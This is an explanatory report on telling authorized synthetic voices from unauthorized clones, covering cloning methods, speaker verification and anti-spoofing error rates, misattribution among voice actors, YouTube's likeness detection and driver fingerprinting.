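# Telling a Person's Authorized Synthetic Voice from an Unauthorized Clone

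## What makes a synthetic voice authorized, and what a system can check

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. That person, the voice owner, may have commissioned the clone, sold the right to make it, or not know it exists. People who lose their speech to illness use clones to talk to their families, celebrities license clones of their voices to read text they haven't seen, and criminals use clones to pose as relatives and executives. All three uses rely on much the same software.

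A clone is an authorized synthetic voice when its use stays within the permission given by the voice's owner. Every such permission has a scope of consent, which is the set of uses, users, languages and dates it covers. A clone can therefore stop being authorized when a licence expires, even though it sounds the same. A right to use someone's recordings does not by itself make a clone authorized. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a paper on speech models that keep track of who is talking, used licensed recordings to make its clones but acknowledges that such licences do not themselves amount to consent for cloning.

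### How software copies a voice

Text-to-speech software turns written text into speech in a chosen voice. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, set out the steps of a current system, which the team released for anyone to download:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A neural network reduces a reference clip, a short recording of the voice to copy, to a speaker embedding: a list of numbers that represents how the speaker sounds.
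3. A language model works through the text and predicts a stream of audio codes. One version uses 12.5 frames a second with 16 codes in each, so 200 codes stand for a second of speech.
4. A decoder rebuilds a sound wave from the codes. The codes and the decoder belong to a neural codec, a learned compressor for audio.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text and makes one person's recorded or live speech sound like another person while keeping the words. In *X-VC* (Chen, 2026), a codec first encodes the incoming speech. A converter then changes the encoded speech to fit the characteristics of a reference clip, and the codec's decoder turns the result into audio. The system processes speech in short overlapping chunks, so the output can follow a live speaker.

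*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026) distinguishes two roles in every converted recording. The person in the reference clip is the one whose voice the listener hears. The driver, whose speech goes into the converter, supplies the words and the manner of talking. One person can fill both roles, for example when a video-call service rebuilds a caller's own voice from a small amount of data.

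Cloning now needs very little audio. Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of reference speech and make it speak another language. Longer clips help up to a point. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) tested a Turkish system on four speakers and measured how closely its clones matched other recordings of the same people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With 60 seconds, the speech was so degraded that a speech recognizer got nearly half the characters wrong.

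Voice cloning no longer requires much equipment. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, released a cloning model that runs in real time on a smartphone. For voice conversion, *Zero-VC* (2026) reports 0.063 seconds of computing on a server processor for each second of speech, which is fast enough for live conversation. Anyone who has spoken in public for a few seconds could have their voice cloned, and almost anyone could have made the clone.

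### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether a recording is "fake" may be asking any of four things.

- Is the speech synthetic? An anti-spoofing detector, a classifier that judges whether speech is human or synthetic, tries to answer this.
- Whose voice does it resemble? This is the job of speaker verification, which compares a recording with reference recordings of an enrolled speaker.
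- Who produced or drove it? For voice conversion this means the driver. For text-to-speech it means whoever chose the text and ran the software.
- Did the voice owner permit this use? The answer lies outside the sound, in a contract or in a consent check, a step that seeks evidence of the owner's agreement before anyone clones the voice.

Six cases show how the answers come apart.

- A dubbed speech: a lecturer asks a service to translate a recorded talk, and the service delivers the translation in the lecturer's own voice.
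- A person who speaks through a clone after losing their voice: Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. A brain implant decodes the words Harrell tries to say and a synthetic version of Harrell's former voice speaks them, an arrangement in use at home for nearly two years according to Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* (2026).
- A licensed avatar: a public figure lets a company run a talking digital double. Speechify, an app that reads text aloud, signed contracts of this sort for the voices of Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and MrBeast, according to the complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026).
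- A licensed voice used beyond its contract: the actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that the AI company Lovo obtained voice samples from them for a supposedly limited project and then sold clones of their voices. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, recount the dispute.
- A chance soundalike: a company clones an actor who agreed to it, and the result happens to resemble somebody else. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, warns that the unrelated person could then sue, with a similarity score as evidence.
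- A scam call: a criminal clones the voice of someone the victim trusts. Sharma and colleagues describe a live video call in which impostors posed as the Ukrainian politician Dmytro Kuleba to question the US senator Ben Cardin.

The table also includes a case that involved no software, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), in which a singer imitated Bette Midler for a car advertisement. The complaint against Google cites this decision.

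| Case | Synthetic? | Resembles | Produced or driven by | Did the person it resembles permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbed speech | Yes | The lecturer | A dubbing service, from the lecturer's own talk | Yes |
| Speech after illness | Yes | The patient | The patient | Yes |
| Licensed avatar | Yes | The public figure | The licensed company | Yes |
| Use beyond contract | Yes | The actor | The licensed company | No |
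| Chance soundalike | Yes | An uninvolved person | A company with another person's consent | Nobody asked |
| Scam call | Yes | A trusted contact | A criminal | No |
| Human imitator | No | Bette Midler | A hired singer | No |

The licensed avatar and the use beyond contract are the hard pair to tell apart. They can match in every column except the last, and can even be the same file, such as an advertisement that was lawful in March but kept running in April after the licence expired. A program that receives only the audio gets identical input both times, so it must give the same answer, however much detectors improve.

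Researchers sometimes treat "synthetic" as if it meant "unauthorized". Gerstner's test of whether software can separate real from fake speech, for example, explicitly excludes legitimate synthetic speech, such as assistive technology for people who cannot talk. That is reasonable for a detection experiment, but a service that blocked all synthetic speech would block Harrell as well as the scammer.

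It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer permission from resemblance. TheWrap reported that David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, learned of the male voice in Google's NotebookLM when friends who noticed the likeness wrote to ask whether he had licensed his voice to the company, which they could not tell from the sound. Greene's lawsuit alleges that Google copied his voice. Google says a paid professional actor recorded it (Android Authority, 2026). If Google is right, the voice is a soundalike. The case was still in its early stages in October 2026, when a judge rejected Google's attempt to have it thrown out (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

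### Similarity scores and their errors

Speaker embeddings turn resemblance into arithmetic. The encoder that Clark and colleagues trained reduces a recording to 192 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with 192 dimensions. To compare recordings *a* and *b*, software usually computes the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

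The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

A system declares a match when the similarity score is above a set threshold. It can make a false match, which pairs recordings of different people, or a missed match, which fails to pair recordings of the same person. In an invented test, ten pairs of recordings from the same speaker score 0.84, 0.79, 0.75, 0.72, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.43. Ten pairs from different speakers score 0.57, 0.49, 0.44, 0.41, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.06.

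| Threshold | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 10%, so this system's equal error rate is 10%. That figure is useful for comparing systems, but a system can operate at a different threshold. A bank worried about impostors would pick a higher one and accept more missed matches. A service looking for possible misuse of an actor's voice might pick a lower one and have people review the matches it finds.

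In Saygili and colleagues' system, for example, the speaker must read a sentence aloud before the system builds a close copy of their voice, and the reading must score at least 0.45 against the uploaded recordings. Saygili and colleagues report that this threshold missed 0.5% of 84 same-speaker pairs and falsely matched 0.45% of 2,460 different-speaker pairs, or about 11 pairs. The first figure is less reliable and must be an estimate, because 0.5% of 84 is less than half a pair. All the recordings also came from 13 people, who form only 78 different pairings. Results from so few voices are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a large population. The 0.45 threshold also can't be carried over to a different encoder, because Kato found that some encoders compress the differences between speakers into a range about a tenth as wide as others do.

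High similarity doesn't show that a human was speaking, either. Clark and colleagues scored cloning systems on 55 sets of recordings in many languages, rating similarity from 0 to 100. A second genuine recording of a speaker averaged 73.8 against the reference clip. Clones from ZONOS3-Mini averaged 81.2, and several other systems also scored higher than the genuine recordings. The last stage of training may partly explain this, because the developers rewarded the model for high scores from the same encoder they used in the test. But the model had already reached 79.8 before that stage. A more likely reason is that real people sound different from one recording to the next, while a cloning model imitates the reference clip it was given. On recordings from uncontrolled settings, genuine speech still scored slightly higher, at 79.3 to 77.3.

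### The harms people report

Sharma and colleagues assembled the broadest account so far of what goes wrong, using three kinds of evidence. They searched four incident databases, including the AI Incident Database and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and manually narrowed 734 keyword matches to 569 incidents. They collected 2,221 Reddit posts and comments. They also invited people in the United States to describe incidents directly, and received 1,067 reports from 187 participants: 96 voice actors, 71 members of the general public and 20 celebrities or other high-profile people.

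Two researchers then labelled the risks. Each independently coded a fifth of every dataset, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and they divided the rest between them. The result is a taxonomy with 82 specific risks in 22 groups, under six headings:

- privacy, safety and data protection, which includes sexual material in a real person's voice and harassment that pairs a clone with the victim's home address;
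- authentication, cybersecurity and espionage, such as clones that defeat voice logins or carry an impostor through a remote job interview;
- information integrity, such as forged news reports and political endorsements;
- individual rights, labor and commercial integrity, which covers the reuse of actors' recordings to build clones and the work they lose as a result;
- platform governance, which includes missing labels and the dismissal of genuine recordings as fakes;
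- psychological and social harm, such as extortion by callers who pose as police.

The taxonomy classifies kinds of harm but doesn't measure how common or severe each one is, as Sharma and colleagues state. Participation was voluntary, voice actors made up just over half of those who reported directly, and the reports mix things that happened with things people expect to happen. One YouTuber, for instance, feared future misuse but said it had not happened yet.

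Many of these harms would persist even with a perfect detector of synthetic speech. Such a detector would help against a forged endorsement, and it would help someone whose genuine recording others dismiss as AI. It would not help a voice actor in the study who had recorded lines for a well-known game. Studios normally rehire the actor for "pick-ups", the short sessions that replace faulty lines, but she says the company cloned her voice and generated the replacement lines instead. She had taken the job and the voice was recognizably hers, so the dispute is about whether the original engagement allowed the company to do this.

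## Why matching a voice does not show permission

The argument that sound cannot show permission has three premises.

1. An authorized clone and an unauthorized one can come from the same model and the same reference audio.
2. Clones with that shared origin don't differ in sound in any way that depends on permission.
3. A detector that receives only sound must treat identical sound identically.

If all three hold, no detector that works on sound alone can separate the two clones, either from single files or on average. Speech generators usually involve some randomness, so two runs rarely produce exactly the same recording. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model produces recording *x*, and *D*(*x*) the probability that a detector flags it. The share of clones flagged is then the sum of *D*(*x*)*p*(*x*) over all possible recordings. That sum does not depend on permission, so the share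 is the same for authorized and unauthorized clones.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 clones, of which 900 are authorized and 100 are not. It runs a detector that catches 99% of synthetic speech. The detector flags 891 authorized clones and 99 unauthorized ones. One in ten of the flagged clones is unauthorized, the same proportion as before.

When authorized and unauthorized clones sound somewhat different, a detector can flag a larger share of the unauthorized ones than of the authorized ones. The difference between these shares can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' sounds, which is 0 when the sounds have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. How well a detector can work therefore depends on how far the premises hold in practice.

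### How well the premises hold

One real case is enough to establish the first premise, and the advertisement that kept running after its licence expired is such a case. A licensee and a scammer working separately can also use the same model and reference audio, because anyone can download Qwen3-TTS and a public figure's interviews work equally well for both.

Many pairs of clones will differ, though, because a licensee may have studio recordings and a paid service, while a scammer uses free software and a clip from social media. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three commercial services whose prices run from about $0.73 to about $645 per voice. A detector could learn that expensive-sounding clones are usually licensed, but it would be detecting spending rather than permission, and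 it would fail when a paying customer cloned someone without asking. Research on source tracing, which Kato reviews, has the same limit. It tries to identify the software that generated a recording, but people with and without permission use the same software.

The second premise fails if one party leaves something in the audio that the other can't. There are two known ways for this to happen:

- The authorized source adds a mark, such as a watermark, and software later looks for it.
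- In voice conversion, the driver leaves traces in the output, such as the manner of talking that Gerstner's system uses. Software can then check whether the driver is the voice owner.

Neither a mark nor the driver's identity shows that a voice was used with permission. The source that a mark identifies may have exceeded its contract, and the voice's owner may have allowed someone else to drive it. Text-to-speech has no driver. Driver traces also seem faint in ordinary speaker embeddings. Kato used a single speaker to drive a large set of voice-conversion clones of Japanese actors, then examined the clones whose closest match was the wrong actor. With one encoder, those wrong actors were no closer to the driver than chance would predict. With another, 12% of the wrong matches were among the 50 actors most similar to the driver, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

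The sound of a recording includes its words. A program could transcribe a clone of a news presenter and detect that it is selling an investment scheme. That is a good reason for suspicion, but whether the presenter agreed to make the advertisement depends on a contract. A system that looks up the contract uses more than sound, so it is not a counterexample to the third premise.

### What speaker verification establishes

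A typical speaker verification system works like this:

1. The person records some speech, and the system averages the embeddings of the pieces into a profile.
2. The system scores each new recording against the profile, with the cosine or with a statistical model that has learned how much one person's recordings normally vary.
3. Many systems then adjust the score by checking how unrelated speakers score on the same recording. This makes one threshold usable across different microphones and phone lines.

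According to Kato, the best encoders have equal error rates below 1% on VoxCeleb, a standard collection of celebrity speech. Those tests compare human voices with other human voices.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, describes authentication as establishing that a claimant is a subscriber whom the service has authenticated before. When someone logs in by voice, a match is evidence of this only if the voice can't be used without its owner present.

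Hong and colleagues measured how badly cloning breaks this assumption. They picked 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, from a public collection and trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of genuine speech per person. Each system then generated another 20 minutes in each voice. The verifier's threshold was strict enough that only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors would get through.

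| Kind of clone | Accepted as the voice owner | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, system A | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Text-to-speech, system B | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 against each other, so the average clone scored in that range or just below it. A threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would also have rejected many real customers.

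Hong and colleagues describe the verification systems as commercial in their abstract, but in the experiment they used a verifier they had trained themselves, with a common design and the VoxCeleb recordings. The results therefore show a weakness in a widely used kind of encoder, but not how often a particular bank's product would fail, especially if the bank also checks the phone number or asks for a code.

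The acceptance rates would have been the same if all 50 people had commissioned their clones. This helps a thief as much as it helps a patient who wants to reach their bank through an authorized synthetic voice.

### What an anti-spoofing detector adds

Developers build an anti-spoofing detector in four steps:

1. They collect human and synthetic recordings and label each one.
2. A front end converts the recordings into features. Older front ends compute measures of the sound spectrum that engineers chose by hand. Newer ones use a large model that has already learned from unlabelled speech, 436,000 hours of it in the best system that Hong and colleagues tested.
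3. A classifier learns which features go with which label and gives each recording a score.
4. The developers choose a threshold, as they would for speaker verification.

This works very well under easy conditions. When the clones in the test came from the same three systems as the clones in training, the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83%, even though the test speakers were not in its training data. A detector with hand-chosen features had a rate of 12.43%.

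Hong and colleagues then added clips from eight newer text-to-speech systems not used in training. The best detector's equal error rate rose to 24.84%. The test had only 157 real and 169 synthetic clips, so the detector mistook about 39 real clips for synthetic and 42 synthetic clips for real. With so few clips, each rate could easily be off by seven percentage points, but the rise is far too large for chance to explain. The new clips may also have differed from the training data in recording quality, which would exaggerate the effect of the new generators.

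The same detector, trained on Mandarin, seems to cope with a new language much better than with new generators. It had equal error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English sets from the 2021 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that give researchers shared test sets for this task. Those scores are weak evidence about current clones, because the 2021 sets predate them.

Background noise with a tenth of the speech's power raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but adding noisy examples to the training data brought it down to 2.55%. Developers can prepare for noise this way because they know roughly what it sounds like, but they can't do the same for a generator that nobody has released yet.

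### Why the combination rejects authorized clones

Verification accepts good clones, and a detector can't tell one human from another. Researchers therefore combine the two in spoofing-aware speaker verification. In the simplest version, a recording must first pass the detector as human speech and then match the enrolled profile. Other systems merge the two judgments into one decision, and Kato cites evidence that these do better than running the checks in sequence. The latest challenge, ASVspoof 5, includes tests of the combined task.

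If both parts work perfectly, the results are as follows.

| Recording | Matches the owner's profile? | Human speech? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner speaking | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Another person speaking | No | Yes | Reject |
| Unauthorized clone of the owner | Yes | No | Reject |
| Authorized clone of the owner | Yes | No | Reject |

The last two rows differ only in their labels. The field's standard task is to accept the enrolled person's own speech as a target and reject everything else, including all synthetic speech. Adding a third category for permitted synthetic speech wouldn't help, because a classifier can't learn from audio alone which synthetic speech is permitted.

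Better detectors make the problem worse for people who rely on clones. A detector with an equal error rate of 24.84% stops about 75% of synthetic speech, and one with a rate of 0.83% stops about 99%. The better detector helps a bank keep out impostors, but a customer who has lost their voice and uses a clone would almost never get through, compared with about one time in four before.

The bank could switch off the detector for customers who register as users of a synthetic voice. Those customers would then depend on verification alone, which accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones in Hong and colleagues' test, so they'd need some other protection, such as a registered device. Rejecting all synthetic speech is reasonable for a login that expects a live human, but it is a mistake to treat the rejection as proof of fraud.

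### When the match points to the wrong person

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a clone at least matches the right person. Kato tested this using about 63 hours of recordings from 1,168 Japanese voice actors, just under two-thirds of the entries in a national directory. Kato cut the recordings into 56,568 segments of three or four seconds. Actors at large agencies are over-represented because most of the audio came from the websites of the 45 biggest.

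An agency that finds a suspicious recording has a harder task than a bank checking a customer's voice. The customer gives a name, so the bank's system makes only one comparison. The agency has to compare the recording with everyone it represents, and each additional person adds another chance of a false match.

Kato first tested whether the actor whose voice was most similar to a sample of genuine speech was the actual speaker. A general encoder, trained mainly to tell English speakers apart, picked the wrong actor 13.3% of the time. A domain-matched encoder, trained on about 989 Japanese voice actors, was wrong 2.7% of the time. Some people appear in both that encoder's training data and Kato's collection, but the encoder did nearly as well on actors it had not been trained on.

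Moving the threshold can't correct these mistakes. If a recording by actor A scores 0.69 against A and 0.71 against B, B comes first wherever the threshold is. Kato therefore tried statistical models that rescore each pair and can change the order. On a smaller group of 497 actors, the best standard method cut the error rate of a four-encoder ensemble from 3.9% to 2.6%, and that of the domain-matched encoder from 1.6% to 1.4%. Two neural networks did no better. Kato concludes that the remaining errors come from the way the embeddings arrange these voices, since none of the scoring methods removed them.

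Even those numbers overstate the system's accuracy, because it could match a segment to another segment of the same recording. When Kato allowed matches only to a different recording, the ensemble was wrong 13.0% of the time, the domain-matched encoder 13.9% and the general encoder 25.8%. This test is closer to the situation of an actor who finds an unfamiliar advertisement online.

Much of the difficulty comes from the actors' range, since one person may narrate a documentary and also voice a cartoon villain. Kato cites a test of ten female actors in which a general encoder's equal error rate was 2.6% when both recordings were in the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed. In Kato's own test of professional speakers reading sentences neutrally, the best rescoring method made no identification errors. Matching should therefore work better for most people than for voice actors.

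### The trade-off for 1,000 clones

Kato next cloned 120 of the actors, once with a voice-conversion system and once with a text-to-speech system, and compared every clone with the profiles of about 1,100 actors. A clone counts as a correct match if its similarity to the right actor reaches the threshold. It counts as a wrongful accusation if it is most similar to the wrong actor and that similarity reaches the threshold. Some clones count as both, because the right actor reaches the threshold but another actor scores higher.

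The table gives the results per 1,000 voice-conversion clones. Each row uses a stricter threshold than the one above. Kato set the thresholds using genuine speech, based on how often two different people's voices would match.

| Threshold | General encoder: correct matches | General encoder: wrongful accusations | Domain-matched: correct matches | Domain-matched: wrongful accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
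| Equal error rate | 682 | 190 | 818 | 15 |
| 10% false matches | 350 | 54 | 761 | 4 |
| 5% false matches | 268 | 21 | 697 | 3 |
| 2% false matches | 188 | 7 | 625 | 1 |
| 1% false matches | 142 | 3 | 571 | 0 |

With the general encoder, the strictest threshold cuts wrongful accusations from about 190 to 3, but it also cuts correct matches from about 682 to 142, so it misses 858 of the 1,000 clones. Each step to a stricter threshold also loses more correct matches per wrongful accusation prevented. Moving from the first row to the second loses about 2.4, while moving from the 5% row to the 1% row loses seven. The bottom figures are rough because 3 in 1,000 corresponds to two of the 720 clones Kato tested.

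An actor who plans to listen to every flagged clip can live with 190 wrong names. A platform that deletes videos automatically can't.

The domain-matched encoder makes more correct matches and fewer wrongful accusations than the general encoder at every threshold in the table. At the strictest threshold, it finds four times as many clones as the general encoder and makes no wrongful accusations. It performs less well on the text-to-speech clones, with 675 correct matches and 47 wrongful accusations per 1,000 at the loosest threshold. At the strictest, which is meant to avoid wrongful accusations, the figures are 347 and 4, so it misses about two-thirds of those clones.

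Voice matching misses some clones partly because synthetic speech occupies a slightly different region of the embedding space from real speech, so a threshold set on real recordings doesn't fit it. Kato checked several other explanations, including compression, the words spoken and the last stage of synthesis, and none accounted for most of the shift. Matching misses crude clones most often. With the domain-matched encoder, clones from the least faithful system in the study matched their targets only 2.9% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't rule out copying, because the public may still recognize the voice in a poor clone.

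This seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, who found that clones often score higher than genuine recordings. The tests differ in language, encoder and cloning system, and more simply in what each clone was compared with. Clark and colleagues used the clip it imitated, whereas Kato used a profile averaged over eight segments. A clone can be very close to one recording and still be some way from the speaker's average.

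### Clones of strangers and voices of nobody

An actor's agency will also encounter clones of people it has never heard of. To simulate this, Kato used each of the two systems to make 390 clones of 65 freelance actors who were not on the roster, so any match was an error.

With the general encoder, 54.4% of the voice-conversion clones and 46.4% of the text-to-speech clones matched an enrolled actor. The domain-matched encoder reduced these rates to 13.6% and 17.9%. The freelancers' genuine recordings produced false matches at almost the same rates, 48.9% with the general encoder and 17.5% with the domain-matched one. The false matches therefore occur because the roster has so many trained voices that a newcomer often sounds like one of them, not because the clones are synthetic.

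The encoders also matched real actors to voices that belong to nobody. Some text-to-speech systems can create a voice from a written description, with no reference recording. Kato generated 60 such voices. The general encoder matched 10 of them to a real actor, and the domain-matched encoder matched seven. The general encoder's false matches typically scored higher than most genuine pairs of recordings from one person, so they could not be identified from the score alone.

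One objection is that the generator may have learned from these actors' recordings and reproduced them. Kato can't exclude this, because the training data is undisclosed. But no invented voice triggered both encoders, and a real copy of an actor probably would have. The rates are also uncertain because they come from only 60 voices from one generator. The 95% interval for the general encoder is 3.3% to 33.3%.

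In the opening argument, a system could recognize the owner perfectly and still not know about the licence. These results add a separate problem, which is that the system may check the wrong licence, as with the chance soundalike. A company's contract with actor A shows where the voice came from, but actor B can still object that the result sounds like B.

Among the 458 people whose agencies published a gender, the general encoder misidentified 24.5% of segments from female actors and 6.3% of segments from male actors. The domain-matched encoder had no such gap, at 2.1% and 2.9%. The size of the general encoder's gap depends partly on who else is in the collection, so it won't be exactly the same for another roster. A single threshold also works much better for some people than for others. With the general encoder, it rejected more than a fifth of the genuine recordings for 63% of actors.

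Kato recommends a system that can decline to answer. When the general encoder set aside the half of the recordings it was least sure about, its identification error rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%. People would then have to judge the other half, and ordinary listeners may not do it well. Kato cites a survey of 798 fans of an online performer, who heard pairs of acted voices. When one voice was the performer's and the other was someone else's, 56% said they were the same person. Each listener heard only one pair of each kind, so this result is preliminary, but it suggests that fans' judgment shouldn't be the final test. Kato concludes that matching can flag recordings for people to check but shouldn't trigger takedowns by itself.

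### YouTube leaves the decision to people

YouTube's likeness detection is the largest attempt so far to use this kind of matching, and it mostly follows that division of labour. It started with faces. In September 2026 the company announced that it would add speaking-voice detection later in the year (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). The voice check is an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). In mid-November, *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) still described the system as face matching. A separate tool for singing voices began to roll out on 4 December (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

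The face system, which the speaking-voice check will join, works in five steps:

1. An adult creator enrols with a government photo ID and a short selfie video.
2. Software turns the video into a template and scans each new upload once for a match. It doesn't scan older videos.
3. Possible matches appear in a queue for the creator to review.
4. The creator asks for removal on privacy grounds, files a copyright request, or archives the match, which leaves the video up.
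5. YouTube decides on any privacy request and may refuse, for example because the video is satire.

The automated part of the process ends at the third step. In April 2026 YouTube warned creators that the queue might include real footage of them, such as clips copied by other channels, so a match didn't even show that a video was synthetic. With the singing tool, the artist or a representative likewise chooses whether to request removal or leave the song up, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026).

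Matches go to the enrolled person, who may be able to say whether they gave permission. A singer, for example, usually knows whether they agreed to a duet with their own clone. But if the singer leaves a video up, that doesn't show that they consented, since they may like an unauthorized song or not think it worth a complaint. People who haven't enrolled get no matches.

YouTube has good reason not to block every match. It offers creators avatars made from their own face and voice, so authorized synthetic likenesses arrive alongside the unauthorized ones. Since August 2026, however, a complaint can have immediate consequences. A person or their representative can file a likeness claim against synthetic content that copies their face or voice, and the claim can block the video completely. An uploader who disagrees has four grounds for a dispute, which PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories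 for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) sets out:

- explicit consent, meaning documented and verified permission from the person;
- parody, satire or public interest;
- the content is authentic, with no AI alteration;
- the person named in the claim doesn't appear in the video.

YouTube's rules treat disclosure and permission as separate matters, so a video correctly labelled as AI-generated can still contain an unauthorized voice clone.

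The consent ground brings in the missing information through a document from outside the recording. It works for a licensed clone of the person who made the claim, but not for a company that has a license from actor A and receives a claim from actor B, who never agreed to anything. That company would have to argue that B doesn't appear in the video, and a similarity score could count against it even if its contract with A is valid. PPC Land notes that YouTube didn't disclose in its announcement how many disputes succeed or whether a human reviews every one.

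## Identifying the person who drives a synthetic voice

Software may be able to check whether the person driving a cloned voice is the person whose voice was cloned. Gerstner, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, calls this check audio avatar fingerprinting. It assumes the speech is synthetic and tries to recognize the driver from how they talk.

Suppose Ana and Ben can both use a voice converter. In the list below, the driver comes first and the voice listeners hear comes second.

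- Ana → Ana: Ana speaks and the output sounds like Ana. This is a self-reenactment.
- Ben → Ana: Ben speaks and the output sounds like Ana. This is a cross-reenactment, and it is what an impostor would produce.
- Ana → Ben: Ana speaks and the output sounds like Ben, which is also a cross-reenactment.

A check that protects Ana's voice should accept her synthetic voice when she is driving it and reject it when Ben is. In both cases the speech is synthetic and sounds like Ana, so anti-spoofing detectors and ordinary voice matching are unsuitable for telling them apart.

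### Origins in talking-head video

Gerstner adapted the idea from video. Talking-head software animates a picture of one person with the facial movements of another. In *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues (2024) set out to identify the person supplying the movements. Earlier psychology experiments had shown that people can tell individuals apart by facial motion alone, even when every animation uses the same average head.

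Their system works in three steps:

1. It locates 126 points on the face in each frame and measures the distance between every pair.
2. A neural network turns the distances from 71 consecutive frames into an embedding.
3. Training pulls together the embeddings of clips with the same driver and pushes apart those with different drivers, whatever face they show.

For each clip, training tries to make this ratio as large as possible:

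*p* = *N* / (*N* + *Q* + *R*)

*N* measures how similar the clip is to others by the same driver. *Q* measures its similarity to clips of the same face driven by other people. *R* measures its similarity to the driver's own clips with their frames shuffled. Including *R* discourages the network from relying on a still expression, such as a smile, instead of the movement that leads to it.

Researchers usually report results on this task as an AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of authorized clips that a system accepts against the share of unauthorized clips it accepts, at every threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen authorized clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unauthorized one. In the earlier invented test, with ten same-speaker scores and ten different-speaker scores, the same-speaker score is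 higher in 96 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means that the system tends to score unauthorized clips higher than authorized ones.

Prashnani and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.85 on 35 people who were not in the training data. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 0.877 by subtracting each frame's features from those of the next. This cancels whatever stays constant, mostly the appearance of the face. The system's AUC on a single still frame was 0.610, so most of the useful information is in the movement.

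These figures are too low for a login. If authorized and unauthorized scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.877 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 21%. *Unveil the Mask* (Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.769 on a newer benchmark, which corresponds to an equal error rate of about 30% under the same assumption. That benchmark includes animation software absent from the training data and requires systems to match a person speaking to the same person listening.

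Changes in the data also cause problems. In *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on three recent avatar generators. The avatars retained traces of the driver, but the systems were highly sensitive to a change of generator or source recordings. Chapariniya and colleagues describe work showing that some models had learned to recognize a clip's dataset instead of its driver.

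### Gerstner's test on voices

Gerstner reused audio of 46 people whom Prashnani and colleagues had recorded on video calls. A single voice converter turned each person's speech into their own voice and the other 45 voices. This produced 1,899 self-driven files (4 hours 45 minutes) and 74,331 cross-driven files (just over 90 hours). A system that rejected every file would be right about 97.5% of them, which is one reason to use AUC instead of accuracy.

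The experiments used TitaNet, an existing speaker verification model. Gerstner first tried it unmodified, enrolling each person with about two minutes of speech they had driven in a mixture of voices. The model ranked the clips well for some people but consistently ranked them the wrong way round for others. Gerstner suggests that the failures involved people whose voices sounded very distinctive or whose manner of talking did not stand out.

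Gerstner then enrolled people with self-driven clips only, as a real service might. In terms of the example, the model accepted Ben → Ana and rejected Ana → Ben, so it was matching the voice rather than the driver. TitaNet was trained to tell human speakers apart, which the sound of their voices normally makes easy. Its embeddings therefore mostly represent that sound, which a converter replaces.

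To change this, Gerstner retrained the model on 40 of the 46 people, labelling every clip with its driver regardless of the voice. Training moved Ana → Ana and Ana → Ben closer together and moved Ben → Ana away from both. Gerstner then tested the model on the other six people, who did not appear in the training data as either drivers or voices.

The retrained model did better at identifying the driver, and Gerstner calls the results promising but preliminary. They consist of one ROC curve for each of the six people before retraining and one after, with no AUC or error rate. With only six people, even if the model had worked perfectly for all of them, it could still fail for up to 39% of the population, at 95% confidence.

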